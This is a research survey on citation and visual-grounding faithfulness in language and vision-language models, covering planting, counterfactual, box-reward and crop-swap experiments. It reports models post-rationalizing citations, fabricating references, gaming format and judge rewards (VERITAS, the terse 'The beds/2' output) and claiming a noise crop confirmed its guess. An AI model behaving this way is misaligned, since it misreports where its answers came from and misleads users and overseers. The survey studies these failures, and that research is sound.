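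Their definition is stricter than the general sense of faithfulness because it also requires correctness. A citation to a passage that the model misread doesn't count as faithful, even though the model used it.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited passage, the model should change its statement or arrive at it some other way. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

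They tested the second condition on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. After the model had answered from five passages, the experimenters copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and ran the model again. Among the cases where the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document:

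- 12 percent of the time if the document was a random one
- 57 percent if the document was relevant but previously uncited
- 55 percent if the model had previously cited the document for something else

Wallat and colleagues found that planting a phrase in a document led the model to cite it in up to 57 percent of trials. They conclude that models post-rationalize up to 57 percent of citations, but the experiment did not measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may sometimes have added the altered document while still citing the original.

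Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, removed that ambiguity by allowing only one citation per sentence. Their main test has four steps:

1. The model answers from five numbered passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The experimenter copies four consecutive words from a sentence to the end of a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite.
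3. The model answers the question again with the same prompt, always taking the most probable next token.
4. A program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, experimenters asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage saying so from an article about him. The experimenters then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

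### Why the test needs a control

A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which it does so:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

In the main test, the second term is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model then repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage.

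The control matters much more in a variant that plants the words in a passage the answer already cites for a different sentence. When the program counts a citation anywhere in the answer, the rate without planting is 100 percent, because the experimenters chose only passages that the answer already cited. Planting the words lowers the rate to between 79 and 90 percent, depending on the dataset. Without the control, those figures would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When the experimenters counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the attributable rate was 11 to 20 percent, though only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

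Wallat and colleagues had no such control. Their description suggests they looked for citations of the planted phrase itself, so this error may not affect their 55 percent figure.

### Search agents trained to give correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training for correct answers makes citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it with rewards for correct final answers. One of them, R-Search, had also received rewards for steps in its search. The table shows the attributable rate in the main test, in percent. The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages and the last uses other web text.

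| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent did detectably better than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3 points worse. That difference was no longer significant when the experimenters planted the words in an unrelated passage or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

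The experiment would probably have detected a change of about 7 points, but it could easily have missed a smaller one that would still matter to users, such as an improvement from 14 to 10 percent. The experimenters switched off the agents' searching and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair, but the agents had learned to search over several turns, and their citations might be more faithful when they choose their own evidence. The unfamiliar setting may also explain why Search-R1 declined to answer 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the original model. The test covers only the questions that each model answered in the required form.

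The results provide little evidence about rewards for citations, because the citation format came from the prompt and no agent had received a reward for following it. They do suggest that rewarding only the answer does not make citations much more faithful.

### Does a moved citation show that the first one was unfaithful?

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for a moved citation. The altered passage does contain the words the experimenter planted, so a model told to use only the numbered passages could be following its instructions when it cites that passage. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. It seems weak in the Ledger case, because four words at the end of a plot summary support the answer much less well than the article does.

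Even if the model chose the new citation by matching words, its first citation may have been faithful. Suppose the model writes its answer from the article about Ledger, and then cites whichever passage shares the most words with the sentence. Its first citation is to the passage it used. The planted words change which passage matches best, but not where the first answer came from. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes a study of one model's internal workings, which found that shallow rules for choosing citations ran in parallel with the process that produced the answer.

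A citation that stays the same can also be unfaithful. A model might remember that Ledger played the Joker, ignore every passage while answering, and then cite the article both times because it is the best match. The 2.9 percent rate on RAGTruth therefore does not mean that the other 97 percent of citations were faithful. The planting test shows how easily copied words can lead a model to cite a passage. An experimenter has to change the facts in the passages to find out whether the answer came from them.

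### Changing the fact in the passages

Abbas and colleagues did this with numbers, mostly dates. If the passages say a film came out in 2008, the researchers might change every 2008 to 1981 and ask the question again. A model that answers "1981" used the passages, and one that still answers "2008" relied on its memory. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on ASQA, a set of factual questions.

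| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models nearly always followed the citation format, and did so about as often when they had not used the passages as when they had. A reward for including a citation would therefore be nearly the same for both kinds of answer.

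The rates in the first column depend heavily on how the experimenters edited the passages. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6 percent of the time when they moved a date by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3 percent when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. An early version of the test left the original date in the passages' titles, so it was still in the model's input, and this roughly doubled the measured rates. Some answers fit neither category. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the altered date and the one from memory, with a comment that the source seemed wrong.

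The test also creates a conflict that is rare in ordinary use, where the passages usually agree with what the model remembers. Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passage for 191 of the 220 facts it could state without any passages. It may rely on memory more often when no passage contradicts what it remembers, but this test cannot measure that.

Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify the answers that came from memory with a standard support check, in which a smaller model judges whether a passage implies a statement, but the check did no better than guessing. They attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That cannot explain the result in their own experiment, because they had removed the remembered value from every passage. A good checker would have detected the mismatch between 2008 in the answer and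 1981 in the passage, so the checker was at fault. Their explanation does apply to ordinary retrieval. If the passage and the model's memory agree, even a perfect support check cannot show which one produced the answer.

### Rewards for citations that exist

Several developers reward citations for pointing to something real. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, trained a search agent that must state after each search whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the relevant ones by identifier. A step earns +1 if three conditions hold, and −1 otherwise:

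- The tags are well formed.
- The agent cites something if it said "yes" and nothing if it said "no".
- Every cited identifier appears in the search results.

An agent could earn +1 at every step by always saying "yes" and citing the first result.

Ma and colleagues argue that an agent trained only on format and answer rewards can learn to make searches that have no effect on its reasoning, which they call tool-call hacking. As evidence, they report that such an agent came to rely on fewer of its search tools during training, but this does not prove that it ignored what those tools returned.

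They therefore combined the citation check with a judge's rating of whether the cited evidence supports the answer, and with a reward computed from an intervention on the evidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, a judge marked 67.2 percent of the agent's answers correct, compared with 61.7 percent for an agent with the same tools but only format and answer rewards. Their main ablation removed the support rating and the intervention reward in turn but kept the citation check, so it does not show what the check contributed.

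Other systems also combine existence with support. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, scores the share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved snippet and adds a judge's score for support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) publishes its weights:

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\bar{F}_1 + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

The first term measures how well the citations are judged to support the claims, and the second measures citation format. A report with perfectly formed citations that support none of its claims would still earn 0.4. *GenProve* (2026) takes a third approach, comparing the model's citations with those in a reference answer. This rewards the model for citing the same sources as the reference, whether or not it used them.

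Citing only papers that exist is harder when the model has no passages and must recall references from memory. *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford student project by Goyal, trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward for citing real papers. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases, and the reward penalized an invented reference twice as much as it rewarded a real one. On 40 medical questions, the share of invented references fell from 85.5 to 76.7 percent. But the reward did not check relevance, and on a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the trained model cited well-known papers about cannabidiol and anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The project was small, with one training run per setting, and did not test whether the cited papers had influenced the answers.

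A reward that counts citations without checking them could encourage models to fabricate them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models, but not in most of the base models. Naboulsi also trained a preference model to predict which of two answers an evaluator would prefer, based only on surface features of the citations. It ranked the post-trained models' answers higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. This shows that a reward based on such features would favor fabrication, but not that one caused the fabrication in these models. Naboulsi notes that the models may simply have been following the instruction to cite.

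### Rewards for reasoning that the evidence supports

A stronger reward has a judge read the evidence. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built such a reward, called VERITAS, for Search-R1. It applies to the agent's reasoning, with or without citation numbers:

$$R = r_{\text{answer}} + 0.05\, r_{\text{evidence}} + 0.02\, r_{\text{final}}$$

For r_evidence, a judge model classifies whether the reasoning after each search draws on the retrieved text. Xu and colleagues trained this judge to match the verdicts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a larger model. For r_final, a program checks whether the answer appears in the last block of reasoning.

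They compared the results with two existing versions of Search-R1, one of which was trained with an additional format reward. The scores are averages over seven sets of questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rewards | Accuracy | Reasoning draws on retrieved text | Answer appears in last reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Answer and format | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| Answer and r_evidence | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
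| Answer, r_evidence and r_final | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

The version with the format reward was about as accurate as the one without it, but its reasoning was much less connected to either the evidence or the answer. Xu and colleagues read its outputs and found that it often started a new search without discussing the results of the last one. It tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer. The required blocks of reasoning contained little more than "I need to find out" followed by the question.

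This is some of the most direct evidence that a format reward can make reasoning worse. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found a similar drop, from 0.685 to 0.241 on NQ. However, the two versions may have differed in other ways, and neither measure involves an intervention. An agent that wrote nothing about a passage would score badly on both, even if the passage had determined its answer.

The gains from VERITAS are less certain because the same judge supplied the reward and measured the use of evidence, so the agent may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. When Xu and colleagues applied r_evidence from the start of training, the judge's score for the use of evidence rose further, to 0.766, but accuracy fell to 0.433. They describe this as a form of reward hacking and avoided it by introducing the reward gradually after the first pass through the training data.

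In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions whose supporting documents annotators had already identified. For some questions, a necessary document was missing and the right answer was "I don't know". A verifier decides whether each reasoning step uses only the annotated evidence. FaithRL then adjusts the single advantage GRPO assigns to each rollout, so that training reinforces only the supported steps when the advantage is positive and penalizes only the unsupported steps when it is negative.

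The answer reward also discourages guessing. If a model starts with a share x₀ of its answers correct and y₀ wrong, a correct answer gets a reward of y₀, a wrong answer gets −x₀ and an unnecessary refusal gets zero. For a model that starts with 60 percent correct and 16 percent wrong, guessing on an answerable question has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the guess has at least a 79 percent chance of being right.

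During training, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's steps that were supported rose from 51.4 to 82.5 percent, while ordinary GRPO produced no meaningful improvement. Across three sets of questions, the trained model gave wrong answers an average of 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 14.4 percent under GRPO, and was correct about as often as it was under GRPO.

These are substantial improvements in grounding, but Gui and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the evidence supports a step. They did not test whether changing the evidence would change the reasoning or the answer. A model that already knows who played the Joker can restate the sentence from the article about Heath Ledger and pass the verifier, just as it can satisfy the judge in VERITAS. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds its reward for cited evidence only when the final answer is correct, so a well-cited wrong answer earns nothing.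 But a model that knows the right answer can still add its citations afterwards and collect both rewards.

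## Does rewarding bounding boxes show where a model looked?

A vision-language model can cite part of an image by writing the coordinates of a box. A program can detect these coordinates as easily as a citation number, and a reader who sees the box drawn on the image may assume that the model found its answer there. Fan and colleagues' training method, GRIT, rewards a model for writing a box regardless of where the box falls, so it is a good test of what rewarding the mere presence of a box can achieve.

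### A reward for writing a box

A model trained with GRIT writes two blocks of reasoning, each between its own tags, and then an answer. Its reward is

$$r = 0.5\,t_1 + 0.5\,t_2 + 0.5\,b + 0.5\,c + r_{\text{answer}}$$

The first four symbols are each 1 or 0. The two t terms check the two pairs of tags, and b checks whether a pattern match finds at least one box. The optional c term, used only for counting questions, checks whether the number of boxes equals the correct count. The answer earns 1 point if GPT-4o judges it correct, plus up to 0.1 for sharing words with the reference answer.

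On a counting question, a wrong answer with correct tags and the right number of boxes receives a reward of about 2.0, while a correct answer with neither tags nor boxes receives at most 1.1.

The model receives no new pixels after writing a box. It continues from the original image and its own text, so the coordinates can affect the answer only as numbers in that text.

Fan and colleagues trained two small models, one of them Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for 200 steps on just 20 questions with images and answers. To check where the boxes fell, they used intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover:

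$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Identical regions score 1, and regions that don't overlap score 0. A box of the right size that sits half its width too far to the left scores one-third. Fan and colleagues pooled all the model's boxes and compared them with all the annotated boxes, so one box around two adjacent zebras could score about as well as a separate box around each.

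The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions about spatial relations (VSR), counting (TallyQA) and objects in a scene (GQA). The first three columns are average IoU and the last three are accuracy in percent.

| Method | VSR, IoU | TallyQA, IoU | GQA, IoU | VSR, accuracy | TallyQA, accuracy | GQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for reasoning with boxes | 0.122 | 0.113 | 0.269 | 37.5 | 33.2 | 39.5 |
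| Supervised training on the same data | 0.216 | 0.284 | 0.475 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 64.6 |
| GRIT | 0.325 | 0.447 | 0.485 | 72.9 | 47.8 | 62.8 |

The boxes moved closer to the annotated regions although no reward depended on their location. The model could presumably locate objects already, and training made it do so while reasoning. Some of the gain may come from the model writing boxes more often, because a rationale without boxes has no overlap to score. Supervised training did about as well as GRIT on GQA, the only one of the three sets that supplied no training questions.

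### Six zebras, seven boxes

In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, the boxes and the reasoning disagree. The model is asked how many zebras are in a picture, and the correct answer is seven. In its first block of reasoning, the model states that there are six zebras, then lists seven boxes. In the second block, it approves the list as accurate and complete, adding that "there are no overlapping or missing coordinates."

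In the second block, the model does not mention the discrepancy between six and seven. It is also wrong about the overlap, since the first two boxes share a strip 14 pixels wide and 18 high. A final answer of either six or seven contradicts part of the rationale. The model wrote "six" before any coordinates, so the boxes could not have produced that number.

During training, this output would earn the full 2.0 points for its tags, boxes and box count, whatever its answer. The second block looks like a check of the first, but only its tags affect the reward.

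### Do the boxes influence the answer?

Fan and colleagues ran two further tests of how the boxes relate to the reasoning. In the first, they drew the model's boxes on one copy of the image and the same number of random boxes on another. GPT-4o then read the reasoning, with the coordinates hidden, and picked the copy that matched it better. It rejected the random boxes more often for GRIT than for the prompted or supervised models, but less often than for 20 rationales written by people.

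This shows that the boxes tend to surround what the text describes. However, random boxes are an easy comparison. A model could also infer the racket from the tennis court, then write a matching box and sentence about the man's hand.

The second test measured attention to the image. For 100 GQA questions, the experimenters deleted the boxes from the first block of reasoning and had the model write the second block again. The model's average attention to the image over the first 50 tokens was lower than when the boxes were present.

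The boxes therefore changed how the model processed the image, which the first test does not show. But the second test measures attention to the whole image rather than the region inside the boxes, and a model may attend to something without using it. Deleting the boxes can also leave broken text, such as a sentence that introduces coordinates but contains none. Neither test measures whether the answer changes.

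A direct test is to hide the boxed region and ask the question again. In one copy of the zebra picture, an experimenter could paint grass over a boxed zebra, and in another, over a patch of ground of the same size. If the model counts the zebras it boxes, its answer should fall by one when the zebra is hidden and stay the same when the ground is.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran this kind of test on video and found that hiding the cited boxes had little effect on NExT-QA. A follow-up helps explain why. When they hid the named objects in every frame, instead of only where the model had cited them, 10.2 percent of correct answers changed, compared with 5.5 percent when they hid areas of the same size elsewhere. This suggests that some answers depended on the objects named in the rationale, even though they didn't depend on the particular boxes cited.

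An experimenter can also change the coordinates without changing the image. This tests whether writing the coordinates affected the answer, which is the causal question. Hiding the region is instead a test of explanatory faithfulness, because it checks whether the rationale points to evidence the model needed to answer.

### Rewarding boxes in the right place

A stronger reward compares the boxes with reference boxes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, used one to train TreeVGR, a model with 7 billion parameters that also receives no new pixels after writing a box. Its reward adds one point for a correct answer, one for the format and up to one for the boxes:

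$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{format}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{\text{recall}} + R_{\text{precision}}\right)$$

If the model writes N boxes and the reference has M, then

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \max_i \mathrm{IoU}(\hat b_i, b_k)$$

$$R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k \mathrm{IoU}(\hat b_i, b_k)$$

where the boxes with hats are the model's. Recall finds the best match for each reference box, and precision finds the best match for each of the model's boxes. Suppose the reference for the tennis photograph is one box around the man's right hand. If the model writes that box and nine others that miss it entirely, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.1, for a box score of 0.55.

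Wang and colleagues added the precision term because the model had learned to list as many boxes as possible. They tested versions with different rewards on TreeBench, their set of 405 difficult questions about small objects, and on V*, an older test of visual search. All versions began with the same supervised training on rationales containing boxes.

| Rewards after supervised training | TreeBench, accuracy | TreeBench, mean IoU | V*, accuracy |
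|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 23.4 | 76.4 |
| Answer and format | 38.0 | 27.2 | 87.9 |
| Answer, format and recall | 0.0 | 78.3 | 0.0 |
| Answer, format and precision | 45.4 | 20.6 | 89.5 |
| All four | 50.4 | 44.0 | 91.1 |

The version rewarded for recall alone had by far the highest overlap but answered nothing, because it kept listing boxes. The version rewarded for precision alone was 7.4 points more accurate on TreeBench than the version with no box reward, but its overlap was lower because it usually left out some of the targets. The box reward clearly helped, but accuracy did not simply rise with overlap. Most of the gain on V* came without any box reward, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training questions from the same source.

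When Wang and colleagues masked the annotated objects in TreeBench, accuracy fell from 54.8 to 33.8 percent for OpenAI's o3 and from 37.0 to 31.8 percent for the model they had trained to produce TreeVGR. These drops show that the masked regions matter for answering the questions. The test did not include TreeVGR itself, so it does not show that TreeVGR's answers depend on its boxes.

A model can draw a correct box without using it to answer, because the reward adds separate scores for the box and the answer. Many questions name the object, so the model can earn the box score by locating it from the wording alone. It can then earn the answer score by using the background or what it learned about such scenes. Wang and colleagues noticed something similar in TreeVGR, where textual knowledge sometimes seemed to overwhelm the model's attention even when the box was accurate.

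### Points without a location check

Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, trained a model called ViGoRL to attach a point to each step of its reasoning. Although the model points to specific places, its reward does not check whether they are the right ones:

$$R = \lambda_{\text{format}}\, r_{\text{format}} + \lambda_{\text{task}}\, r_{\text{task}}$$

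The format term requires correct tags and valid coordinates, and the task term scores the answer. The model first learned to write points from about 30,000 examples, which a larger model had produced by searching through alternative reasoning steps.

On SAT-2, a test of spatial reasoning, the 3-billion-parameter version reached 62.9 percent, compared with 50.0 percent for ordinary GRPO with a reward for tags and answers. A version with the same kind of initial training but no coordinates reached 58.7 percent, so about two-thirds of the advantage over ordinary GRPO remained without coordinates.

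People judged that 72.8 percent of ViGoRL's points referred to the region the text described. They also rated how much the points helped them understand the reasoning, giving accurate points 3.81 and inaccurate ones 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings concern grounding and plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a point can help a reader follow an argument that the model did not use.

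One version of ViGoRL receives an enlarged crop of the image around each point it requests. Its format reward includes a bonus of 0.2 for each new point at least 10 pixels from all earlier ones, up to four times. This discourages repetition, but the model could earn the full bonus by requesting four points in an empty sky, spaced this far apart.

### Scrambling the coordinates

Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, tested directly whether models use the coordinates they write. Each time a model wrote a coordinate, a program replaced it with a random one, and the model continued from the altered text. Replacing the coordinates only after the rationale was complete would have made the test too weak, because a model that had already written "therefore A is to the left of B" could still answer from that sentence.

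Yan and colleagues sampled 20 outputs for each question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they scrambled the coordinates. MultihopSpatial and SpatialMQA test spatial reasoning, and CountQA tests counting. iVGR is another model that writes coordinates as it reasons, and the last row shows results for a model they trained themselves.

| Model | MultihopSpatial | SpatialMQA | V* | CountQA |
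|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeVGR before reinforcement learning | −0.62 | −0.50 | +0.55 | −0.18 |
| TreeVGR after reinforcement learning | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.08 | −3.19 |
| iVGR | −0.93 | −0.41 | −0.99 | −2.64 |
| Yan and colleagues' model | −3.63 | −2.50 | −4.16 | −3.88 |

Except on counting, TreeVGR was about as accurate with random coordinates as with its own, so rewarding it for correct boxes had not made its answers depend on them. Reinforcement learning did make it depend more on coordinates for counting, perhaps because about a fifth of the training questions were counting problems.

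The average can stay the same even if individual answers change, as long as about as many become right as become wrong. TreeVGR may also have used information from a region before writing the box's coordinates. The box would then identify the right evidence even though writing it made no difference, but only hiding the region could test whether this happened.

Models relied less on their coordinates when the coordinates in their training data were less accurate. Yan and colleagues replaced increasing shares of the training coordinates with random ones. Scrambling a model's coordinates at test time lowered its accuracy on MultihopSpatial by 3.63 points when none of the training coordinates had been replaced, but by only 0.15 points when all of them had. As the random share grew, accuracy without scrambling hardly changed on spatial reasoning and perception, but it fell steadily on CountQA.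 A model trained on random boxes can therefore keep writing boxes and do about as well on many tasks, so good accuracy is weak evidence that a model's boxes affect its answers.

Yan and colleagues suggest that coordinates help when an object is hard to identify in words. A model can refer to "the man with the racket" without coordinates, but it needs some other way to keep track of 40 similar eggs. In their synthetic tasks, coordinates helped much less once the objects had text labels.

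Coordinates can also matter when the system's design makes the reasoning depend on them. In *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026), one step finds the relevant boxes and a separate step reasons with them. Accuracy on V* was 93.2 percent with the system's own boxes and 93.7 percent with reference boxes, but lower with random boxes. Random boxes lowered the trained system's accuracy less than the base model's. The paper describes this as robustness, but it could also mean that the trained system's answers depended less on the boxes.

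### Required evidence fields

Some reward schemes from 2026 require more than coordinates. *SER* (2026), which trains models to reason about video, gives full format credit only if the reasoning contains readable claims about what the model is attending to, where it is and when it appears, along with a rationale and an answer. An output with an answer but incomplete claims gets partial credit. This format reward ensures that there are claims for a separate reward to check, and the paper states that the format reward is not meant to measure grounding.

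In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma3-4B to write the name of each important object next to its box or point. The reward weights a correct answer at 1.0, each of the two format checks at 0.1 and the location of the objects at 0.5. The location score for boxes is their IoU with the reference regions, and the score for points depends on how many fall inside the right objects.

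Adding the location reward raised accuracy on all six tests with boxes, for example from 66.8 to 68.1 percent on VSR and from 34.9 to 37.7 percent on MultihopSpatial, but made no consistent difference with points. The reference objects came from rationales written by larger models, so the reward taught the model to locate objects that another model's explanation had mentioned. Zhang and colleagues did not remove any of those objects to see whether the answers changed.

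They also report that models trained to write boxes or points did far better than a model trained to reason in words alone. But the text-only model's responses had become steadily shorter during training, and it scored 4.8 percent on MultihopSpatial, down from 22.7 percent before training. Yan and colleagues used some of the same annotated questions with a different base model and got a stronger text-only baseline. After reinforcement learning, writing coordinates raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points on two counting tests and lowered it on three of six spatial tests. The benefit of writing coordinates for spatial questions therefore seems to depend heavily on how well the text-only model trains.

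### Rewards that change the image

*Evidence-RL* (2026) argues that better judges of the text cannot solve this problem. A reward that depends only on the question and the output cannot distinguish two identical texts, such as those from the two copies of a model that saw the tennis photograph. TreeVGR's reward also uses annotations of the image, but a more general version of the argument also applies to it. If two models give the same outputs and earn the same rewards on the same images, we cannot tell from these which model used the evidence.

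The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions. It applies only when the two models behave alike on all the training images, so carefully chosen images can partly replace an intervention.

The alternative that *Evidence-RL* proposes is to change the image during training. For each answer y to a question q about an image I, it replaces the model's internal representation of a region Ω with an average of the surrounding area, and measures how much less likely the answer becomes:

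$$s(\Omega) = \log \pi(y \mid I, q) - \log \pi(y \mid I_{\setminus\Omega}, q)$$

It then compares the drop for a region likely to contain the evidence with the drops for three other regions of the same size:

$$m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{s(\Omega_{\text{evidence}}) - \operatorname{mean}(s_{\text{other}})}{\operatorname{std}(s_{\text{other}}) + \epsilon}\right)$$

A correct answer earns more when m is high. In one example, two rollouts gave the correct answer, "4", to a question about a car's wheels, so a reward based only on the answer would have been the same for both. The first assumed that a sedan has two wheels at the front and two at the back, and earned 0.11. The second found one front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare in the picture, and earned 0.78.

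With this reward, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 73.8 percent accuracy over nine tests, compared with 61.2 percent for a version trained on the same data with a reward for correct answers only. Part of the difference arose because the comparison version got worse at general reasoning, with its score on MMMU falling from 66.2 percent before training to 36.0 percent. The result on FREAK is more informative because that test includes pictures that contradict expectations, such as glasses with only one arm. The new reward raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on FREAK from 12.2 to 26.4 percent, which suggests that the model relied more on the image and less on what such objects usually look like.

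The evidence regions came from existing object annotations, not from boxes that the model had written. The reward therefore favors answers that depend on an annotated object, whether or not the rationale mentions it. When the researchers applied the same measure to the whole rationale instead of the final answer, the model learned to score well by writing almost nothing. On counting questions, its reasoning averaged 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 when the measure covered only the answer. For example, when asked how many beds a picture showed, it wrote only "The beds/2".

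## When a model zooms into an image, does its answer depend on what it sees?

A model trained with GRIT writes the coordinates of a box but never receives an enlarged view of what is inside it. In crop-and-zoom reasoning, the model can write the coordinates of a region, and a program cuts that region out of the original picture and enlarges it. The crop joins the question, the whole image and the model's earlier text as input for everything the model writes next. The model can then request another crop or give its answer. This helps with large photographs because small details can get lost when a model processes the whole picture at once.

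A model that zooms into an image can still ignore the crop. After zooming in on the man's right hand in the tennis photograph, it can answer "a tennis racket" from the whole image, which is still part of the input, or from a guess it has already written down. The crop would still make the explanation seem faithful by design, because the reader can look at it too and it came before the answer. The model can also describe something that the crop does not show.

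The crops a model requests may not show the right object. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu et al., 2025) tested DeepEyes and PixelReasoner, two models trained with reinforcement learning to request crops, on V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in high-resolution pictures. GPT-4o judged whether each crop contained the object in question. DeepEyes produced at least one such crop for 57 percent of the questions it answered correctly, and PixelReasoner did so for 43 percent. *CodeV* calls these crops faithful, but a crop can contain the right object and still not influence the answer.

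### Taking the crops away, or swapping them

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested that influence directly. They began with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what can affect what. It contains the image I, the question Q, the model's request for a crop T, the returned crop O and the answer Y. The answer can come about by three routes:

- **(I, Q) → Y.** The model answers from the whole image and the question.
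- **T → O → Y.** The request determines the crop, and the content of the crop affects the answer. A reader of the transcript assumes this route.
- **T → Y.** The request affects the answer whatever comes back. For instance, a model that has written that it will zoom in to confirm the racket may become more confident that it is a racket.

In a rollout with several crops, each crop can also affect the next request.

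The first intervention removes the tool and tells the model to reason step by step from the whole image. The second keeps the tool but replaces every crop with one of the same shape from a random part of the same image, and the model can react to these crops as it continues. The table shows accuracy on V* in percent. The last two columns show how often the model reached its limit of 12 crops when the crops were random, and its accuracy when the experimenters then forced it to answer.

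| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Reached limit | Random crops, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 | |
| PixelReasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 | |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 | |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 | 73.0 |

DeepEyes was equally accurate with real crops and with no crops. With random crops, its accuracy was 0.5 points higher, a difference of one question. In one rollout, DeepEyes had to identify what a glove was made of. It wrote that the glove looked like rubber and requested a crop to confirm this. The experimenters returned a square of colored noise, and the model wrote that the glove was "indeed made of a flexible material that matches the appearance of rubber."

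Thyme's small change means less, because the model requested only about one crop for every ten questions. Hou and colleagues found that it often reasoned as if it had cropped the image when it had not.

Random crops lowered Mini-o3's accuracy by 64.2 points. The model often detected that a crop did not match its request and tried again, so it averaged 9.1 crops per question, up from 2.1. Part of the drop came from counting rollouts that reached the limit without an answer as wrong. Forcing an answer at the limit recovered only 13 points for Mini-o3, compared with more than 40 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

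The drop that remains shows that the answers of Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models depend on what the tool returns, but it overstates how much they need the tool. Mini-o3 scored 82.3 percent with no crops, so the random crops apparently confused or misled it as well as withholding evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell by 60.7 points with random crops but by only 29.3 with black squares. In one case it treated the black square as a technical fault and went back to the whole image.

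The effect of having the tool also varied widely by task. Across all five sets of questions, it ranged from a loss of 3.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B to a gain of 21.3 points for Mini-o3.

### Visual Evidence Gain

The third intervention replaces a single crop and leaves everything before it unchanged. At a chosen point in the rollout, the experimenters insert the tag that opens the answer and read off the probability of each option. From these they compute the gap between the correct option y* and the strongest wrong one:

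$$g = P(y^*) - \max_{y \neq y^*} P(y)$$

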